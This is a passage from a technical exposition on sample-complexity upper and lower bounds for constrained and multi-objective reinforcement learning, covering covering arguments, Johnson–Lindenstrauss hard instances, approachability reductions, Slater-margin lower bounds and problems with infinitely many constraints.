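up to constants and a term in log(1/δ), where C_P and C_D measure the regret of the two learners. No m is visible, but C_D can contain one. The weights sum to 1, which keeps the range of the weighted cost free of m and therefore C_P as well. For the weights, Stradi and colleagues suggest gradient steps, which make C_D of order H·√m. The fourth power turns this into m². Multiplicative updates would give H·√log m, and hence (log m)². (This calculation does not come from a cited paper.)

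The difference hardly matters in the small problem. If C_P is of order H·X·√A, as for SV-OPS, it is about 4,500, while H·√(2m) is 141 for a hundred constraints and reaches 4,500 only at about 100,000 constraints.

Additional constraints can still make safe learning much harder by reducing the margins. When ζ falls as 1/m, as in the network with a fixed number of slots for bulk traffic, the leading term in the MA-OPS bound grows in proportion to m. Since d can't be larger than ζ, the term for its search grows at least as fast as m².

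## Which growth with the number of constraints is forced by lower bounds?

An upper bound shows that some algorithm can learn from a given number of episodes, and a better proof may reduce that number. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can learn the hardest problems of a given size from fewer than a certain number of episodes. To show that a factor of m, the number of constraints, is unavoidable, the proof must use problems that get harder as constraints are added while S, A, H, ε and the Slater margin ζ stay fixed.

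The strongest candidate for a lower bound that grows with the number of constraints comes from a related problem. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) studies an agent with d objectives and users who weigh them differently. For example, some passengers of a self-driving car want a steady ride, and others want fast acceleration.

### Preparing for every preference

Each objective gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and a preference vector w assigns it a weight. The agent knows the objectives but not the transition probabilities. In the online version, an adversary announces a new w before every episode, and regret compares the agent with the best policy for that w. In the exploration version, the agent sees no preferences until it finishes collecting data, and must then produce an ε-optimal policy for any w.

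For the online version, the upper and lower bounds on regret agree up to logarithms:

√(min{d, S}·H²SAK).

For exploration, the algorithm needs min{d,S}·H³SA/ε² episodes and the lower bound is min{d,S}·H²SA/ε², which leaves a gap of a factor of H. With S = 20, the regret bound for 20 objectives is about 4.5 times the bound for one, and adding more objectives doesn't raise it further.

The factor min{d,S} in the upper bound comes from a covering argument. Let V*_w be the largest reward still obtainable from each state under preference w. For a single w, this function doesn't depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error (P̂ − P)V*_w. To cover all preferences at once, the proof uses a grid of about (3H/ε)^d points. A small change in w changes V*_w by at most H times as much, so accuracy on the grid implies accuracy everywhere, and the logarithm of the number of points is proportional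 to d. The proof can instead cover every function on S states with values up to H, which takes about (3H/ε)^S points and makes the logarithm proportional to S. The algorithm uses whichever is smaller.

Wu and colleagues also report an error in the upper bound of Zhang, Ma and Singla for exploring on behalf of N tasks. The proof treats certain errors as independent of later policies when they aren't, and repairing it with a cover would add a factor of S. A version of the algorithm by Wu and colleagues needs log(N)·H⁴SA/ε² episodes, which keeps the dependence on N logarithmic and avoids the extra factor of S. The reported error doesn't affect the lower bound for N tasks.

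### The hard instance

The lower bound starts from a small problem that Jin and colleagues designed for exploration without rewards. From one state, each of A actions leads to one of d next states, and each next state has probability between (1 − ε)/d and (1 + ε)/d. After exploration, a preference may assign reward to any group of next states. To find a good action for every possible group, the agent needs on the order of d/ε² samples of each action.

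The full instance is a binary tree with n leaves, each with its own copy of the small problem. Transitions within the tree are deterministic. After acting at a leaf, the agent moves to a state where it stays until the episode ends, so small errors add up over the remaining steps. Each copy therefore requires on the order of dAH²/ε² episodes. Each episode reaches only one leaf, so the n copies together require n times as many. Since n is of order S, the total is on the order of dSAH²/ε² episodes.

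This works only if each leaf is worth visiting under some preference. A separate objective for every leaf would take n objectives. Wu and colleagues use far fewer by applying the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which n vectors can be nearly perpendicular in a space of dimension only order log n. They assign each leaf one of these vectors and set its reward to the inner product of its vector with the chosen leaf's vector. The reward is then nearly 1 at the chosen leaf and nearly 0 at all others.

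The proof thus needs d to be at least of order log S, which the printed theorem does not state. The constants are also large. The lemma requires more than 51,200·log(n + 1) dimensions, so it uses fewer objectives than one per leaf only when the tree has more than about 690,000 leaves.

The lower bound on regret uses an adversary that knows the true transition probabilities and always picks the preference for which the agent's current policy is worst. An online algorithm with too little regret against this adversary would soon have good policies for every preference, which would contradict the lower bound for exploration.

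Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and the number of objectives d ranging from 1 to 30. Regret over 5,000 episodes rose with d. This is weak evidence that the problem itself becomes harder, because the algorithm's exploration bonus contains √min{d,S} and so grows with d by design.

### The lower bound needs large weights

The scale of the weights creates a difficulty for the lower-bound proof. (The argument in this subsection does not come from a cited paper.) The paper requires the weights to sum to 1, and the proof keeps this condition. In the small problem, the probabilities with which two actions lead to a given next state differ by at most 2ε/d. If the weights sum to 1, the expected rewards of the two actions also differ by at most 2ε/d. The lemma requires only accuracy ε/12, which any action achieves without exploration once d is at least 24.

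In the original argument by Jin and colleagues, every next state can have a reward of up to 1, so each preference weight can be as large as 1. Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that their results extend to weights with bounded entries, and the construction works with such weights.

If the weights do sum to 1, the number of samples needed in the small problem grows only logarithmically with d. An agent that knows the average of each objective to within 0.1 also knows every weighted average to within 0.1. The table gives the number of samples per action that Hoeffding's inequality requires for this accuracy when A = 5 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number needed to know the probability of every group of next states to within 0.1.

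| Objectives d | Weights sum to 1 | Each weight up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 380 | 610 |
| 100 | 495 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 725 | 347,000 |

This is the same as the distinction between limiting the sum of the Lagrange multipliers and limiting each one separately. The Slater bound limits the sum of the optimal multipliers, so constrained problems resemble the middle column.

### From preferences to constraints

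The upper bound does carry over to constrained learning. Miryoosefi and Jin show how to turn any algorithm that explores without rewards into one for constraints:

1. Explore until the data are good enough to plan for every weight vector θ in the Euclidean unit ball.
2. Find a near-optimal policy for the current θ, play it for one episode and record the total of each cost.
3. Move θ by a gradient step towards the direction in which those totals lie outside the permitted set.
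4. Repeat the second and third steps, and output the mixture of all the policies.

The vector θ plays the role of the Lagrange multipliers. The distance from a cost vector V to a convex set C equals the maximum of ⟨θ, V⟩ − max_{x∈C} ⟨θ, x⟩ over all θ in the unit ball, so reducing this quantity moves the mixture's cost vector closer to C. Finding a policy whose cost vector lies in a given set is called approachability. To maximise reward as well, the algorithm adds a reward target as another requirement and uses binary search to find the highest attainable target.

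The loop needs on the order of H²·log(m/δ)/ε² episodes, which is small next to the exploration phase. The total is

min{m, S}·H⁴SA/ε²

episodes, up to logarithms and a term of order 1/ε. Compared with Wu and colleagues' H³, the extra H arises because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. For problems in which f features describe each state and action, the bound is f³H⁶/ε², with m only in the logarithm.

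According to Miryoosefi and Jin, an earlier approachability algorithm by Tiancheng Yu, Yi Tian, Jingzhao Zhang and Suvrit Sra has a sample complexity bound of min{m,S}·H³SA/ε². This is a factor of H smaller than their own bound because the algorithm uses a variance-based bonus, which an agent can't compute during reward-free exploration. The earlier algorithm also has a regret bound, while Miryoosefi and Jin's approach guarantees only a good final policy.

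Both results assume that the cost vector lies in the unit ball, so converting them to costs in [0,1] multiplies the number of episodes by m.

That extra factor comes from the Euclidean distance, and a different measure removes it. (The following variant does not come from a cited paper.) The worst excess of a policy is the largest value of Σᵢ θᵢgᵢ over non-negative weights that sum to 1, where the shortfall from the reward target counts as one more excess. Wu and colleagues' exploration prepares the agent for all such weights, if it takes r and each 1 − cᵢ as objectives. Exponentiated gradient can then update the weights in on the order of H²·log(m)/ε² episodes. For transitions that don't change from step to step, the total is

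min{m, S}·H³SA/ε²,

with each cost in [0,1] and violation measured by the worst constraint. No Slater margin is necessary.

This bound takes the smaller of the two extra factors from the simulator setting, S and m. It improves on the S²AH²/ε² episodes needed by the online method of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues only when m·H is less than S. With S = 20 and H = 10, this holds only for a single constraint.

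### Does the lower bound apply to constraints?

Wu and colleagues point out that learning is no harder than with a single objective when the preference is fixed or drawn from a fixed distribution, because the agent can predict what it will have to optimise. They also distinguish their problem from a CMDP, which has one known objective.

The multipliers in a primal-dual run fall between fixed and adversarial ones. They respond to the agent's policies, but the algorithm designer chooses the update rule, the step size and the permitted region. An adversary that knows the true transition probabilities can look for the preference on which the agent does worst, whereas the multiplier update uses only the measured constraint excesses. The agent also has to output only one policy at the end, rather than a good policy for every multiplier vector.

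The small problem becomes a constrained one if cost i equals 1 when the agent ends in next state i, and each of the m = d costs has a limit. The agent has to choose probabilities for A actions. If it knows each cost of each action to within ε/2, it also knows each cost of every mixture to within ε/2. It can then loosen all limits by ε/2 and solve a linear program without exceeding any original limit by more than ε. This takes on the order of log(mA/δ)/ε² samples per action, as in the middle column of the table, even though the limits concern the same d next states. (This comparison does not come from a cited paper.)

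The constraints test only m particular groups of next states, while preferences with large weights can test any of 2^d groups. The part of the lower bound that grows with d therefore disappears when the agent has constraints instead of arbitrary preferences.

A problem with many states could still be harder, because a policy then combines many choices, giving A^S deterministic policies. The known proofs require accuracy either for all policies, which introduces a factor of S, or for all Lagrange multipliers, which introduces a factor of m. Neither the lower bound of Wu and colleagues nor the one for unconstrained learning shows that the smaller of these factors is unavoidable for a constrained agent. The disputed factor is at most S, up to logarithms, so with 20 states it is at most 20 however many constraints there are.

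### A logarithm that no algorithm can avoid

Vaswani and colleagues remark that having to estimate K unknown constraint functions raises the number of samples by a factor of at most log(K + 1). A simple example shows that some logarithmic growth is necessary. (The example and its proof sketch do not come from a cited paper, though the technique is standard.)

An agent chooses between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and has m noisy costs, each 0 or 1, which the agent observes together. The second has zero reward and zero costs. Each cost has a limit of ½. The agent doesn't know which of m + 1 cases holds. In one case, all m costs of the first action average ½. In each of the other m cases, a different one of these costs averages ½ + 2ε and the rest average ½.

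Take ε = 0.1. In the first case, the agent must play the first action with probability at least 0.9 to come within ε of the optimal reward. In each of the other cases, one of the first action's costs averages 0.7, so the agent can play that action with probability at most 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 without exceeding the limit by more than ε. The agent must therefore find out whether any of the m costs is too high. The second action leaves slack of ½ in every limit, so ζ doesn't shrink as m grows.

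Let Lⱼ be the probability of n observations when cost j is too high, divided by their probability when no cost is. If no cost is too high, the average of the m ratios Lⱼ has mean 1 and variance

((1 + 16ε²)ⁿ − 1)/m.

The division by m is possible because the ratios for different costs are uncorrelated. When the variance is small, the data look nearly the same whether or not one of the costs is too high. An agent that fails with probability at most 0.05 in every case needs a variance of at least 3.24, which requires

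n ≥ ln(1 + 3.24·m)/(16ε²).

For ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 9 observations for one constraint, 36 for a hundred and 65 for ten thousand. The union bound with Hoeffding's inequality showed that 185, 415 and 645 observations are enough. These numbers are roughly 10 to 20 times larger, but both bounds grow like log m.

The same bound holds when the agent knows all costs but not the transition probabilities. Suppose the first action leads to one of S next states. Let cost j equal 1 on half of these states, with the halves chosen so that any two share exactly a quarter of all states. When S is a power of two, there are S − 1 such halves. In the first case all next states are equally likely, and in case j the states in half j are more likely than the rest. The ratios are again uncorrelated, so the bound holds for up to S − 1 constraints. The growth can't continue without limit, because with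 known costs some algorithms have sample bounds that don't depend on m.

This argument doesn't give a lower bound in which log m is multiplied by SA, because measuring m costs of a given policy takes on the order of H²·log(m)/ε² episodes, however many states there are. Giving the agent many actions, each of which exceeds a different limit, may not force a larger bound. A policy that mixes these actions spreads the excess over many constraints, and may satisfy all of them even if the agent doesn't know which action exceeds which limit.

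### A smaller margin forces more samples

Under strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of

SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

simulator samples, up to a factor of log(1/δ), for γ close to 1 and ε small enough. It matches their upper bound for one constraint.

They explain the factor 1/ζ² with two actions. Write H for 1/(1−γ). Action 1 earns H and exceeds the limit by ζ, and action 2 earns nothing and stays ζ below it. Playing each half of the time meets the limit exactly and earns H/2. Now suppose the agent underestimates the slack of action 2 by ε′. To be safe it plays action 2 with probability

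ζ/(2ζ − ε′) ≈ ½ + ε′/(4ζ),

and loses Hε′/(4ζ) in reward. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.25, the loss is 10ε′. To keep it below 0.1, the agent must know the cost to within 0.01, which takes a hundred times as many samples as an accuracy of 0.1.

In the full construction, a binary tree leads to S + 1 branches. In each branch, the agent can enter a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, or leave for a state that gives no reward but provides slack. In S of the branches, the rewarding state offers A actions, which differ only in the probability of staying. The remaining branch has a single action. In the default problem, this action has a slightly higher probability of staying than the others, so its branch is the best choice. In each of SA alternative problems, one of the other actions is slightly better than this one.

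The difference in expected time spent in the rewarding state is only of order ε′ = εζ(1−γ), which has little effect on reward by itself. But time in that state also helps meet the constraint, so the better action lets the agent enter it more often, which raises the total reward by order ε. A learner must therefore test all SA actions, and distinguishing any one of them from an ordinary action takes on the order of log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε′²) samples. With fewer samples, the data are too likely under both problems, and the learner will choose the default branch too often when that branch is wrong.

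The construction has one constraint. Adding m − 1 limits that no policy can exceed keeps the problem equally hard, provided that they leave at least as much slack as the first. The bound therefore holds for every m, but it doesn't grow with m at fixed ζ. (The consequences in the rest of this subsection do not come from a cited paper.)

The lower bound can grow when additional constraints reduce the margin. Adding the third flow to the router cut ζ from 2.5 to 1, which raised the factor 1/ζ² from 0.16 to 1, a 6.25-fold increase. If ζ falls as 1/m, the worst-case number of samples among problems with that margin must grow at least as m². The corrected upper bound for the simulator algorithm of Buckley and colleagues then grows as m³, so at least two of its three powers of m are necessary for this class of problems. A particular network with the same margin may still be easier, because it may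 not contain the hard choices used in the lower-bound construction.

### Infinitely many constraints

In some tasks, the number of constraints m is infinite. Zhang, Peng and colleagues give the example of a ship that has to keep its pollution below a threshold at every point of a region. Another example is an underwater drone that must not exhaust its battery, whatever the salinity, temperature and currents. Each point or set of conditions y adds a constraint with its own cost function and limit.

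When the costs are known, a continuum of constraints needs no extra samples, as the earlier bound showed. If the agent has to measure the costs, the dimension p of the space of conditions replaces log m. (This calculation does not come from a cited paper.) Suppose the space is a cube with sides of length 1, and moving a distance x within it changes each one-step cost and each limit on total cost by at most x. Over ten steps, a total cost then changes by at most 10x, so a grid with spacing 0.01 keeps the change between neighbouring points within 0.1. The grid has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a million in three, but the logarithms of these counts are only 9.2 and 13.8. The logarithm is proportional to p, so it stays moderate unless p is large.

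A grid ignores what the agent knows about neighbouring constraints, so Zhang, Peng and colleagues add only the most violated constraint in each round. Their bound on the number of rounds is of order

(D·L·√(S²A·p)/((1−γ)ε))^p,

where D is the diameter of the space and L measures how quickly the constraints change. For S = 20, A = 5, 1/(1−γ) = 10, ε = 0.1 and D = L = 1, it rises from about 40 million rounds in two dimensions to 460 billion in three. All of these rounds use the same data.

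The same paper has a second algorithm, SI-CPO, for problems with too many states to list. At each step, it looks for the constraint with the largest estimated excess. If that excess is within a tolerance, the algorithm changes the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it changes the policy to reduce the excess. It uses no Lagrange multipliers, so it has no region of multiplier values to cover. Up to logarithmic factors, SI-CPO needs on the order of 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) steps and 1/(ε⁴(1−γ)¹⁰) samples, provided the policy approximation error is at most of order ε. Neither bound contains p. However, finding the worst constraint is a separate optimisation problem at each step, and it can be difficult when the excess has many local maxima.
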